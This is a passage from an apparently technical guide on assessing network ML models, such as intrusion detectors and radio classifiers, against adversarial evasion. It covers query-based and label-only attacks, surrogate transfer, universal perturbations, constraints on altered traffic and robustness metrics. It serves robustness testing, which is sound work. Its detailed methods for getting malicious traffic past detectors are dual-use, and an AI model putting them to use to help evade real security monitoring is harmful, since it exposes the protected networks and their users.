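where h is a small number and eᵢ changes only feature i. On the linear detector with h = 0.1, the two scores for the first feature are 0.36 and 0.20, and the slope is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, exactly the weight. This takes two queries per feature, or 512 for a radio model with 256 inputs, and the attacker has to repeat them after each step. ZOO reduces the cost by updating only some of the inputs at a time.

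Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the features at once. It draws a random list v of +1s and −1s and estimates the whole gradient from two queries:

((g(x + h·v) − g(x − h·v)) / 2h) · v

A single gradient estimate can be badly wrong. With v = (1, 1, 1), the estimate for the linear detector is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), which has the wrong sign for the second feature. The average of the estimates over many random lists approaches the true weights.

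Square Attack does not use gradients. It picks a random square patch of an image, changes it as far as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the change if it moves the model's score closer to a misclassification. Patches are effective because neighbouring pixels are related. The columns of a flow record have no meaningful order, so an assessor who uses Square Attack on flow records should change random groups of features instead of patches.

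GenAttack uses genetic search, which maintains a population of altered inputs. In each round, it ranks the inputs by score, combines the best ones, adds random changes and discards the rest. This method works on models that have no useful gradient, but it needs many queries.

### Attacks that use only labels

When an attacker can see only the model's output labels, most small changes to an input have no visible effect. Boundary Attack therefore starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Zolotukhin, Miraghaie and colleagues (2022), in *On Assessing Vulnerabilities of the 5G Networks to Adversarial Examples*, describe the attack as a random walk along the boundary between the two labels.

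HopSkipJump walks less randomly. Each round has three parts:

- It tries random changes around a point on the boundary and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong label.
- It moves in that direction, starting with a long step and halving it until the label is still wrong.
- It uses a binary search between the new point and the original input to return to the boundary.

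For the linear detector, an attacker could start from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which has a score of −0.20 and is labelled normal. A binary search towards the malicious flow tries 0.7 for the first feature (malicious), then 0.55 (normal), then 0.625 (normal), and converges on 0.65. The resulting perturbation has a norm of 0.35, which later rounds would bring closer to the minimum of 0.283.

These attacks are slow. Even on their own computers, Zolotukhin and colleagues had to change HopSkipJump's default settings to get results in a reasonable time. An attacker who spreads out queries to a live detector to avoid suspicion would need far longer. The final input is partly a normal flow, so the assessor has to check that it still carries out the attack.

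### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker who can make few or no queries to the target model can train a surrogate model, run a white-box attack on it and hope that the resulting examples also fool the target. *A Holistic Review* calls this a transfer-based attack and contrasts it with query-based attacks, which use the target's outputs to refine each example.

The attacker first needs inputs and labels. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, a malicious application records the target model's inputs and the labels it produces. An attacker outside the network may find a substitute for the labels. Zolotukhin and colleagues describe an attack on a spectrum-sharing system in which a model detects radar signals and determines whether a base station may transmit. The attacker records the radar signals as inputs and uses whether the base station transmits as the label. For channel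 estimation, where the model's output never leaves the base station, they conclude that the attacker would need a separate dataset.

The Open RAN study trains several kinds of network on the recorded data and selects as its surrogate the one that agrees most often with the target. Its results show that agreement is a poor predictor of how well an attack transfers to the target. A ResNet50 surrogate agreed with the target on 98.8% of inputs, but the universal perturbation made from it left the target 76% accurate at the largest budget. MobileNetV2 agreed on only 83%, and its perturbation reduced the target's accuracy to 60%. An assessor should therefore attack through several surrogates, including some that copy the target badly, because one poor result may mean only that the surrogate was a bad choice.

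### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation u has to work on most inputs without any further calculation:

‖u‖ ≤ ε, and f(x + u) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − ζ of inputs

where ζ is the share of failures that the attacker accepts. The usual algorithm starts with u = 0 and goes through a set of sample inputs. If the current u already fools the model on an input, the algorithm moves on. If not, it finds a small extra change that does, adds it to u, and shrinks u back to the budget. It repeats this until u fools the model on enough of the samples. For a targeted version, each extra change must lead to the chosen label.

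Linear detectors are an easy case because the best perturbation is the same for every malicious flow. In the example, lowering the first and third features by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 reduces any flow's score by 0.32, which hides every malicious flow that scored below 0.32.

The attacker needs gradients, from the target or a surrogate, to calculate u but not to use it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, choose the extra changes more carefully. For each input, they run PGD many times with slightly different settings and measure how far each result lies beyond the decision boundary. They then update u in the direction that increases the largest of these distances, because a result far beyond the boundary should also work for neighbouring inputs. A second version puts more of the budget into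 the features that matter most to the detector's decision. It outperformed earlier universal attacks in their tests, which assumed white-box access.

### Generative models

A generative model learns to produce data that resembles its training data. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces samples while another learns to distinguish them from real data. An attacker can add a detector's response to the training signal, so that the generator learns to produce traffic that looks real and that the detector labels "normal". Four of the 20 IoT studies that *A Holistic Review* tabulates use some form of GAN.

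A diffusion model is trained on data with more and more random noise added, and learns to reverse each step. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to alter flow records. It first identifies the features that are relatively independent of the rest, then perturbs only those with the diffusion model, because changing the others would produce contradictory records. Its success rate was up to 29.93% higher than those of FGSM, PGD and a related gradient method. The altered flows were also harder for separate detectors of adversarial examples to spot. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance, one detector's score was up to 0.267 lower than against the older attacks, and another's was up to 0.534 lower.

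Kumar and colleagues tested this only in feature space. A generative attack also needs a lot of training data, which an outsider may not have.

### Models that do not choose a label

The algorithms above try to change the label a model assigns. To attack a model that doesn't output labels, the assessor has to choose a different quantity for the attack to maximise or minimise, and decide what counts as success.

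**Predicted quantities.** For a model g that predicts a number or a list of numbers, the attack can maximise the error:

maximise ‖g(x + δ) − y‖² over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the true value. Almost any δ changes the prediction a little, so success needs a threshold, such as an error that costs the user 10% of their data rate. Zolotukhin and colleagues attack channel estimation by maximising the difference between the real and predicted channels, and measure the damage by the data rate that results. If the assessor does not know y and uses the original prediction g(x) instead, the gradient at the starting point is exactly zero. FGSM then does nothing, while PGD's random start avoids the problem.

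**Anomaly detectors.** Many anomaly detectors train only on normal data. An autoencoder, for example, compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar inputs well and unusual ones badly, so the system raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold τ. With R(x) as the reconstruction of x, the evasion problem is:

minimise ‖x + δ − R(x + δ)‖² until it falls below τ

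Reversing the objective causes false alarms. The altered input appears twice in the formula, so a white-box attack must account for both occurrences when it calculates the gradient.

**Reinforcement-learning controllers.** These models learn by trial and error which action brings the most reward over time. A common design estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest value. An attacker who can alter the observed state can look for a δ that leads to a bad action in the real one:

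minimise Q(s, a'), where a' is the action the controller picks after observing s + δ

For a quick test, the assessor can treat the controller's normal action as the correct label and run FGSM or PGD. This counts every changed action as a success, even if the new action is almost as good. A better test runs the controller for a long period and measures the total reward it loses, since bad actions that may do little harm alone may together exhaust the network's capacity.

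The attacker can also use reinforcement learning. Zolotukhin and colleagues describe an attacker that sends fake requests to a slicing controller. The attacker observes how many blocks of radio resources are free, chooses how many to request, and receives a reward for every fake request the network serves. From these rewards, it learns which requests take the most capacity from real users. It doesn't need a copy of the model, but it must know which resources are free and which requests succeeded. The model that Zhang and colleagues attacked was also trained by reinforcement learning, but it labels flows as benign or malicious, so attacks on it can use the ordinary classification objective.

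### Tree ensembles

Random forests were the target in three of the six case studies described earlier. Each tree applies a series of tests such as "more than 500 bytes?" The result is the same for 501 bytes and for 900, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the output jumps at the threshold. FGSM and PGD therefore have no useful gradient to follow. ZOO and SPSA often fail too, unless h is large enough to cross a threshold.

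An attacker without access to a random forest's trees can use Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump or genetic search, none of which needs gradients. The attacker can also train a neural network as a surrogate, craft adversarial examples against it and try them on the forest. This can work, but a failed transfer is weak evidence that the forest is robust, because the two kinds of model have differently shaped decision boundaries.

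With white-box access, the assessor can read the thresholds. For a single tree, the assessor only needs to compare the input's path with every path that ends in the desired label, and make the smallest set of changes that moves the input onto one of them. A forest is harder because one change may affect many trees. The assessor can write all the thresholds and votes as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem that includes yes-or-no variables, and use a solver to find the smallest change. This gives an exact answer but may take too long for large forests. A simpler search moves one feature at a time just past a threshold and keeps the move that shifts the most votes.

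### Matching the algorithm to the test

| Algorithm | What the attacker needs | Work for each input | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | One gradient calculation | Quick check; exact for linear models |
| BIM, PGD | Gradients | Tens of calculations for each start | Most damage within a fixed budget |
| DeepFool | Gradients | A few rounds, longer with many labels | Fast estimate of the smallest change |
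| Carlini-Wagner | Gradients | Often thousands of calculations | Closer estimate of the smallest change |
| JSMA | Gradients | One round for each pair of features | Attackers who control few features |
| ZOO, SPSA, Square, genetic search | Scores | Hundreds to many thousands of queries | Models with visible scores |
| Boundary, HopSkipJump | Labels | Often thousands of queries | Tree ensembles; detectors that visibly block traffic |
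| Surrogate and transfer | Similar data, or recorded inputs and labels | Training in advance, then any white-box attack | Targets that allow few or no queries |
| Universal perturbation | Gradients of the target or a surrogate, in advance | One addition | Attacks with little time |
| Generative model | Training data and usually a surrogate | Training in advance, then one or more passes | Altered data that resembles real data |

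An attacker may have the access an algorithm requires but not enough time to run it. In the Open RAN study, an xApp had to decide within a second. FGSM needed 1.4 seconds per input with MobileNetV2 as the surrogate and 4 seconds with the larger DenseNet121, so 64.5% and 87.5% of the inputs, respectively, went through unaltered. A universal perturbation met the deadline. For the slower rApp, PGD took almost 30 minutes to alter 500 inputs, about 3.6 seconds each, which is feasible for a few cells but not for thousands. An assessor who wants to know how fragile the model is doesn't face these limits and can let the slowest algorithm run overnight, as long as they don't present the results as evidence that an attacker could do the same in real time.

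No algorithm is reliably the strongest. DeepFool did the most damage to the xApp when the researchers altered each input separately, while FGSM produced the best universal perturbation. Zolotukhin and colleagues compared 16 algorithms on 5G tasks and found that the best one depended on the model and the budget. They recommend running as many as possible and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each input. Any success proves that the model can fail at that distance, but a failed attack may only mean that the algorithm missed a perturbation that works. A tester using only FGSM on the digit classifier above would have overestimated its robustness about fivefold.

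With a fixed budget, the equivalent rule is to count an input as vulnerable if any algorithm succeeds on it. Averaging the algorithms' success rates would understate the success rate of the strongest attack. The assessor should apply the rule separately to each level of access, because a result from PGD doesn't show what an attacker who sees only labels could achieve.

Variety matters more than the number of algorithms, because similar attacks add little. BIM and PGD, for example, are nearly the same method and tend to fail together. For a neural network, a sensible minimum is PGD with restarts, one attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and one that does not use gradients. Published IoT work often falls short. Six of the 20 studies in *A Holistic Review* list FGSM, one lists Boundary Attack, and none lists ZOO, SPSA, Square Attack or HopSkipJump.

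### Toolkits

Assessors rarely need to write these algorithms themselves. Zolotukhin and colleagues took theirs from four open-source toolkits: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Foolbox, CleverHans and Advbox. The user supplies a model, an input with its label, a definition of success and a way to measure δ, and the toolkit runs the chosen attack. Such toolkits also include defences and measures of robustness. ART accepts tree models from common libraries as well as neural networks, which makes it convenient for testing intrusion detectors.

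The same attack name can stand for different settings. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD without the random start, while the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the random start as an option within PGD. Another assessor would therefore need more than the name "PGD", so a report should also give the toolkit and version, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, and the number of queries allowed.

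Both documents describe early versions of the toolkits, and their attacks, defaults and supported libraries change between releases. Before choosing a toolkit, an assessor should check the date of its latest release and confirm that it runs with the current version of the model's software. The linear detector is a good first test of the toolkit. FGSM should leave the label unchanged at ε = 0.17, where the score is 0.008, and flip it at ε = 0.18, where the score is −0.008.

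## Keeping altered traffic and signals physically possible

The attack algorithms above return a list of altered numbers. To use that list against a network, an attacker needs packets, a radio signal or a physical event that the network's software will turn into those numbers, and in many cases none exists.

### Three places to make the change

Raw-data space lies between feature space (the table of numbers the model takes as input) and problem space (the real traffic or signals). There, the assessor edits a recording, such as a packet capture, and then runs the normal feature extraction on it.

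Apruzzese and colleagues, who used this method in their 5G case studies, treat an edit to a recording as equivalent to a real change if the threat model allows it, all dependent values are updated, and the result stays within the limits of the data format, such as a TCP payload of 0 to 1,500 bytes. However, a real server might respond differently to longer packets, while the recording still contains the server's responses to the original packets. Apruzzese and colleagues expect this effect to be minimal for the TCP connections they padded.

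Working backwards from features to traffic is much harder. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Feature extraction discards information, so many different captures can give the same flow record, and some records match no capture at all. Attackers usually cannot follow a gradient through it either. They have to try changes to the traffic, extract the features and see how close they get. If the algorithm asked for x + δ, the attacker typically ends up with:

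x + δ + η

Here η stands for side effects, the feature changes that come with making the traffic valid. They can help or hurt the attack. In the slicing case study, for example, padding also moved some packets into other flow records.

### Tests for a valid change

Suppose a flow record lists 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 500 bytes. If an algorithm raises the byte count to 6,000 and changes nothing else, no traffic can produce the record, because 10 packets totalling 6,000 bytes have a mean size of 600. Either the mean must rise to 600 or the packet count must rise to 12. Other values may also depend on the byte count. For example, if the flow lasts two seconds, its rate rises from 2,500 to 3,000 bytes per second.

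A change has to pass four tests:

- **The attacker controls it.** Say the camera sent 800 of the 5,000 bytes and a server sent the other 4,200. A record with 10 packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean of 400 is arithmetically correct, but the camera would have to remove 1,000 bytes from the 800 it sent.
- **Dependent values agree.** Totals, means, rates, minimums and maximums must all describe the same packets.
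- **The protocol accepts it.** Packet counts are whole numbers, packets have size limits, and a UDP flow has no TCP flags.
- **The malicious purpose survives.** The altered traffic must still do its damage.

*Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) illustrates the last test with a short denial-of-service attack, which overloads a server with rapid requests. An attacker could increase the minimum gap between packets to look harmless. The altered traffic record is valid as long as the minimum gap stays below the maximum, but the requests may become too slow to overload the server.

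Pierazzi and colleagues add that a change should look plausible to a person who inspects it and survive ordinary processing. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that perturbations lost some of their effect during such processing, when the traffic was saved to a capture file and read back in.

These tests can rule out an attack. The linear detector from the previous section has weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 and gives the flow (1.0, 0.4, 0.6) a score of 0.28. An attacker who can change only the third feature must lower it by more than 0.28/0.3 = 0.93, from 0.6 to below −0.33, which is impossible for a duration or a packet count. Even at zero, the score is still 0.10 and the flow still counts as malicious. An attacker who also controls the second feature can evade the detector by setting the third to zero and raising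 the second from 0.4 to just above 0.6. The detector's robustness therefore depends on which features the attacker controls as well as on its weights.

### Building the limits into an attack

The simplest method is a mask that freezes every feature the attacker cannot control. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used flow records with 82 features and let the attacker change 42 of them, including the sizes and timing of the packets the attacker sends. Server responses, TCP flags and protocol fields stayed fixed.

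Projection moves an altered record back to the nearest allowed values after each step. Zaro's version clips values to the range in the training data, rounds whole-number features, and puts each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. These corrections do not guarantee that a record is physically possible. Zaro checked eight formulas that held for every unaltered test flow, such as bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. After projection, 74% to 93% of the altered flows still violated at least one formula, depending on the attack and the budget.

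A better method is to change a few basic features and recalculate those that depend on them. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) does this with the duration and the packet and byte counts in each direction. Two of these five features describe packets coming back from the other machine, which an attacker can influence only indirectly. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) puts some indirectly controlled features in a separate category, for statistics that an attacker can shift only by repeating behaviour across many flows. It also recalculates dependent values, but does not claim that every resulting record matches an editable packet trace.

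Another option is to allow only actions that the attacker can certainly take. The attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) changes only when the attacker's own packets are sent. Many industrial detectors divide traffic into time windows and calculate features for each one. With one-second windows, delaying a packet from 0.98 to 1.01 seconds moves it into the next window and changes the counts and averages of both. The features remain consistent with one another because they are still calculated from real packets. The attacker doesn't need to query the detector. In tests on two industrial datasets, the attack reduced detection for flows with enough packets to redistribute and had almost no effect on the others. An attack that queried the detector succeeded more often.

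### What the limits cost the attacker

Early results suggested that keeping altered traffic possible made attacks only slightly less effective. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) learned their rules from training data, allowing a feature to appear with a protocol only if at least one training flow contained both. They built these rules into JSMA, the attack that changes a few features at a time. When the modified attack switched a UDP flow's service to FTP, which runs over TCP, it also switched the protocol to TCP and set any feature that does not occur with TCP to zero.

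With white-box access, more than 95% of the attempted inputs got the label the attacker wanted. Of the successful examples, an average of 73% also fooled neural networks trained on other parts of the data. A universal perturbation that followed the same rules transferred at an average rate of 97%. When the attacker controlled only a random set of features, success began to fall at about 12 of the 41 features and was still just under 50% with five.

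The rules do not test whether the attack still works. A malicious UDP flow changed into a TCP flow labelled FTP is different traffic and may no longer do what the attacker wanted. Many of the successful examples set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most IRC flows in the data were benign. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged that checking attack behaviour is difficult, so they tried random restrictions. However, the features a real attacker can change are not random and may be the ones the model uses least.

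Vitorino and colleagues came closer to testing whether altered traffic still serves the attack's purpose by learning separate patterns for each type of attack. Their method records the range of each feature and the combinations of values that occur within a class, and makes only changes that fit both. In the denial-of-service example, the minimum gap cannot exceed the largest minimum gap recorded for that class. The attacker sees only the detector's labels and has up to 30 attempts.

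One study tested tree-based detectors on two IoT datasets and calculated accuracy on malicious flows only. On IoT-23, which was recorded from real devices, all four detectors scored above 99% on unaltered traffic when they only had to separate malicious from benign flows. On altered traffic, the worst fell to 68%. On Bot-IoT, which came from a testbed with some simulated devices, one fell to 26%. When the detectors also had to name the type of attack, one model's accuracy on IoT-23 fell to 32% if any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, but only to 58% if the label had to be "benign". Much of the drop therefore came from confusing one type of attack with another, which would still have raised an alarm. Keeping altered traffic within recorded values makes it more likely that the attack still works, but does not prove that it does.

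#### Filtering out invalid examples

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, instead ran seven standard attacks without constraints and discarded the invalid results. Their filter requires a single protocol, a service and flag that belong to that protocol, and values of 0 or 1 in yes-or-no fields. On one dataset, NSL-KDD, it rejected 80.3% of the examples from the attack that produced the most invalid ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced the fewest.

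The researchers then tested how well examples made against one neural network transferred to other models. The table shows their "severity" score, in percent, before and after filtering.

| Target model | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.8 → 1.7 | 35.8 → 25.6 | 36.3 → 25.6 |
| Decision tree | 38.0 → 2.4 | 32.8 → 23.3 | 37.0 → 23.3 |
| Random forest | 48.0 → 4.3 | 39.2 → 31.4 | 41.6 → 4.3 |
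| Nearest neighbours | 38.4 → 0.9 | 35.3 → 25.8 | 35.4 → 44.1 |
| Convolutional network | 54.4 → 0.2 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 23.8 → 10.0 |

PGD, which changes every feature, loses nearly all its effect under the constraints. Attacks that make smaller or fewer changes keep much of their effect against most of the simpler models. Grini and colleagues conclude that constraints often amplify an attack's impact, but their transfer tests show an increase in only one case, JSMA against nearest neighbours. That increase also suggests that the scores with and without constraints cover different sets of examples, because removing examples from a fixed total cannot raise a success rate.

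The 80.3% figure also depends on the filter. The paper's text describes rounding yes-or-no fields to the nearest whole number, but its pseudocode converts them to integers, which in many programming languages turns 0.9 into 0. A filter that did this would reject far more examples. However, the filter does not check sums or means, so it would accept the impossible record with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 500.

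#### Searching within the rules

Filtering measures how often an algorithm that ignores the rules produces valid records by chance. An attacker who knows the rules would search only among valid records, and the attack may lose much less of its effectiveness. Zaro tested this by recalculating the eight formulas after every step of the attack. At the largest budget, a convolutional network detected 18.7% of the altered attack flows without the recalculation and 20.7% with it. A transformer, another kind of neural network, detected 66.7% without it and 65.6% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the original examples were impossible, but the attack also worked when it followed the formulas.

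The mask may have hindered the attacker more. Zaro used an exact search for allowed changes that would get a flow past two tree-based detectors. At the same budget, which lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about five, the search proved that no such change existed for at least 98.8% of the flows. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that the trees rely on server responses and flags that the mask had frozen. The tree models that Vitorino and colleagues tested did much worse, but their attacker could also alter ports, protocols and flags and had no comparable limit on the size of the changes. The datasets also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

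### Radio signals and sensor readings

For radio attacks, physics sets most of the limits. If an attacker transmits a perturbation a from a separate device, the receiver gets:

r = s + h·a + n

where s is the wanted signal as it arrives, n is noise, and h describes how the path from the attacker weakens the perturbation and rotates its phase. In a channel with strong echoes, h becomes a filter instead of a single number. The classifier sees the perturbation δ = h·a, so the attacker has to choose a to produce the right δ after the journey.

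To produce a perturbation with power ‖δ‖² at the receiver, an attacker must transmit it with power ‖δ‖²/|h|², where |h| is the factor by which the path scales the signal's amplitude. If the path reduces the amplitude to a hundredth, the attacker must transmit 10,000 times the power that arrives. An assessor should therefore limit the transmitted power and calculate ε, the limit on the perturbation at the receiver, from it, because a device that can produce a large perturbation from across the room may produce a negligible one from across town.

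The attacker usually has to guess the channel h. For a model that is close to linear, a phase error of θ in that guess multiplies the perturbation's effect by cos θ. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, 90 degrees removes it, and a larger error moves the score in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended.

A perturbation made for 128 particular samples has to line up with them in time. At a million samples per second, each sample lasts a microsecond, in which a radio wave travels 300 metres. The attacker can't wait to hear the signal, calculate a perturbation and still hit the same samples, so they need a predictable signal or a universal perturbation. If the attacker's carrier frequency is also off by one cycle per 128 samples, the perturbation's phase turns full circle during the input and its effects largely cancel out. That error is 7.8 kHz at this sampling rate,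 or about three parts per million of a 2.4 GHz carrier, and cheap oscillators are often less accurate than that.

To allow for these errors, an attacker can look for a perturbation that works on average over many channels and delays:

maximise the average of L(s + h·shift(a, τ), y), with ‖a‖² ≤ P

where τ is the timing error and P is the power limit. The result is weaker than a perturbation made for one known channel.

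Adding δ directly to recorded I and Q samples assumes the attacker has solved all these problems. A more realistic test draws a random channel, delay and frequency error for each attempt. An attacker who controls the transmitter has an easier task because the perturbation travels with the signal, but the message must stay readable.

Sensor readings have physical limits too. The water in a large tank cannot warm by 30 degrees in a second, and a pump's pressure and flow have to be consistent with each other. An attacker who shakes or heats a sensor has to work within these limits. An attacker who controls the gateway can send any numbers, but a simple consistency check may reject those that break the limits.

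### What impossible examples are worth

Grini and colleagues argue that impossible examples exaggerate the danger and can lead operators to spend their defence budgets badly. They are right if the question is how often an attacker would succeed. Some recent work still does not constrain its attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that all five of its attacks make unconstrained changes, which can produce records no real flow could generate.

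Training on physically impossible examples can still make a model more resistant to realistic attacks. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared PGD with FENCE, an attack that updates related traffic features together. All of the FENCE examples obeyed the constraints on botnet traffic, but none of the PGD examples did. Detectors trained on the PGD examples still resisted every FENCE attack on all three botnet datasets, including one on which the original detector had resisted none. PGD was also about eight times faster than FENCE.

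The likely reason is that both attacks pushed the features in nearly the same direction. For Windows malware, where the directions differed, training on impossible examples gave little or no protection against realistic ones. An engineer therefore needs some realistic examples to test whether impossible ones, which are easier to generate, are a good substitute. The botnet result also covers only one realistic attack, which itself works in feature space.

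A search that includes impossible inputs can also provide evidence of safety. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if there is a successful feature-space attack that obeys the feature constraints. So if an exhaustive search over a wider set of changes finds no attack, no real attack exists within that set. Zaro's exact search gives this kind of guarantee for most of the flows it tested, up to the chosen budget and for the features the mask left free.

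A successful feature-space attack proves that a real attack exists only if the attacker can turn every allowed feature change into real data, which is usually possible for image pixels but rarely for network traffic. An assessor should therefore treat impossible examples as a sign of where the model is weak, but leave them out of the attack success rate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 altered flows fool a detector, 200 of those obey the rules of real traffic, and 150 of those 200 still work as attacks when rebuilt as packets. The demonstrated success rate is then 15% rather than 70%.

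## Measuring vulnerability and comparing models

After an attack, the assessor has the original inputs, the altered versions and the model's output for each. The same results can look alarming or harmless depending on what the assessor counts and which total they divide it by.

### Counting wrong outputs

Suppose a test has N inputs. Input xᵢ has the correct label yᵢ, x'ᵢ is the altered version of xᵢ, and #(...) is the number of inputs that meet the condition in parentheses.

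| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | #(f(x'ᵢ) = yᵢ) / N |
| Untargeted success rate | #(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / #(f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) |
| Targeted success rate | #(f(x'ᵢ) = t) / number of attempts, using only inputs that did not have label t before |
| Evasion rate | #(malicious and f(x'ᵢ) = benign) / #(malicious) |

The untargeted rate leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong, because the attacker did not cause those errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that not every study leaves them out.

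In a hypothetical test with 1,000 attack flows and 99,000 benign ones, the detector catches 900 of the attack flows before the attacker alters them and 180 afterwards. The 100 it missed at first still get through. The untargeted success rate, which measures the effect of the alterations, is 720/900 = 80%. The evasion rate, which measures how much of the attack traffic now gets past the detector, is 820/1,000 = 82%.

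Accuracy hides nearly all of this. If the detector raises false alarms on 5% of the benign flows, it labels the other 94,050 correctly:

before: (94,050 + 900) / 100,000 = 94.95%

after: (94,050 + 180) / 100,000 = 94.23%

A detector that never raised an alarm would have 99% accuracy here, so balanced accuracy is more informative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign flows let through, and it falls from 92.5% to 56.5%.

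Testing on a mix of altered and unaltered attacks also understates how much the alterations reduce detection. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested 15 detectors on 205,224 altered attack flows together with 230,879 unaltered ones. The average share of attacks caught fell from 87% to 67%. If the detectors still caught 87% of the unaltered flows, they caught only about 45% of the altered ones and missed about 55%. This is consistent with the average attack success rate of 0.56 in the paper's results, but not with the 0.41 in its abstract.

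Alatawi also proposes a single score, the Robustness Index:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and an attack succeeds whenever the detector labels an altered flow normal. In the worked example, the detector under attack scores 0.42, while a useless detector that flags every flow as malicious scores 0.50 because no attack evades it. Alatawi recommends reporting the index alongside its components, and the components are the safer basis for choosing a detector.

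### Measuring the size of the change

For an attack that looks for the smallest change, the main result is a distance:

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The average perturbation distance is the mean of d(x) over the test inputs. An algorithm may not find the smallest perturbation that works, so the distance it finds is only an upper limit on d(x). Averaging only the successful attacks also leaves out the inputs that were hardest to attack. If an attack succeeds on three inputs at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and fails on two others, the mean of the successes is 0.2. The median over all five, with failures counted as infinitely far away, is 0.3.

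Radio engineers compare the perturbation's power with the signal's, usually in decibels:

perturbation-to-signal ratio = 10 log₁₀(‖δ‖² / ‖x‖²)

Power is proportional to the square of the norm, so a perturbation with 10% of the signal's norm has 1% of its power, or −20 dB relative to the signal. Zolotukhin and colleagues set budgets of 1%, 10% and 100% of the average norm in each dataset, which correspond to −40, −20 and 0 dB for a signal of average norm. For a signal with half the average norm, the 10% budget is 20% of the signal's norm, or −14 dB. Adding the signal-to-noise ratio in dB gives the perturbation's power relative to the background noise. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a −20 dB perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power.

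Budgets in different norms need converting before they can be compared. If an attacker may change each of n features by up to ε, the Euclidean norm of the perturbation can reach ε√n. With 14 features and ε = 0.05, that is 0.187. The change a budget allows also depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose packet sizes range from 0 to 1,500 bytes with a standard deviation of 300. A budget of 0.1 allows a change of 150 bytes if the assessor scaled the feature to run from 0 to 1, but only 30 bytes if they divided it by its standard deviation.

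### Queries and time

For attacks that query the target, the assessor should report the success rate at several query limits. The average number of queries per success is misleading on its own because it leaves out the inputs on which the attack failed. Queries also take time in a live network. An attacker who sends one every ten seconds needs almost 14 hours to send 5,000.

The average time to craft an adversarial example can hide slow cases, so a more useful measure is the share of inputs that the attacker can alter before the model acts.

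### From wrong outputs to network damage

A wrong output may cost the network little or a great deal, so an assessment also needs measures of the service itself.

The bit error rate is the number of wrong bits divided by the number sent. Receivers normally accept or reject data in blocks, and the block error rate is the share of blocks with at least one error left after correction. If bit errors are independent, a block of n bits fails with probability:

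1 − (1 − bit error rate)ⁿ

One wrong bit in 1,000 therefore spoils about 63% of 1,000-bit blocks.

The sum-rate is the theoretical data rate for all users together, per unit of bandwidth:

R = Σ log₂(1 + SINRₖ)

A user's SINR is their signal power divided by interference plus noise. If the best antenna beam gives a user an SINR of 15, their rate is log₂(1 + 15) = 4. An attack that makes the model choose a neighbouring beam with an SINR of 13 is a complete success if judged by the predicted label, but it lowers the rate by only 5%, to 3.81. Zolotukhin and colleagues therefore divide the sum-rate under attack by the rate that the best beam or a perfect channel estimate would give.

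Throughput is the amount of data delivered per second, so failed blocks and retransmissions reduce it. A service-level violation occurs when a customer gets less than the contract guarantees, and the violation rate is the share of customers or measurement periods in which this happens. Apruzzese and colleagues note that older contracts mainly covered overall availability, while 5G contracts are expected to set terms for individual clients or services. Averages can hide violations of these terms. For example, if 50 customers are each guaranteed 10 megabits per second and receive 12, an attack that cuts five of them to 6 lowers average throughput by only 5% but violates the guarantee for 10% of customers.

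### Making a fair comparison

Two models are comparable only if the attacker has the same knowledge, controls the same features and has the same budget against both. Comparing them at a single budget can still mislead, because one model may resist small changes better and the other large ones. The assessor should therefore plot attack success at several budgets, from zero up to the largest change the threat model allows.

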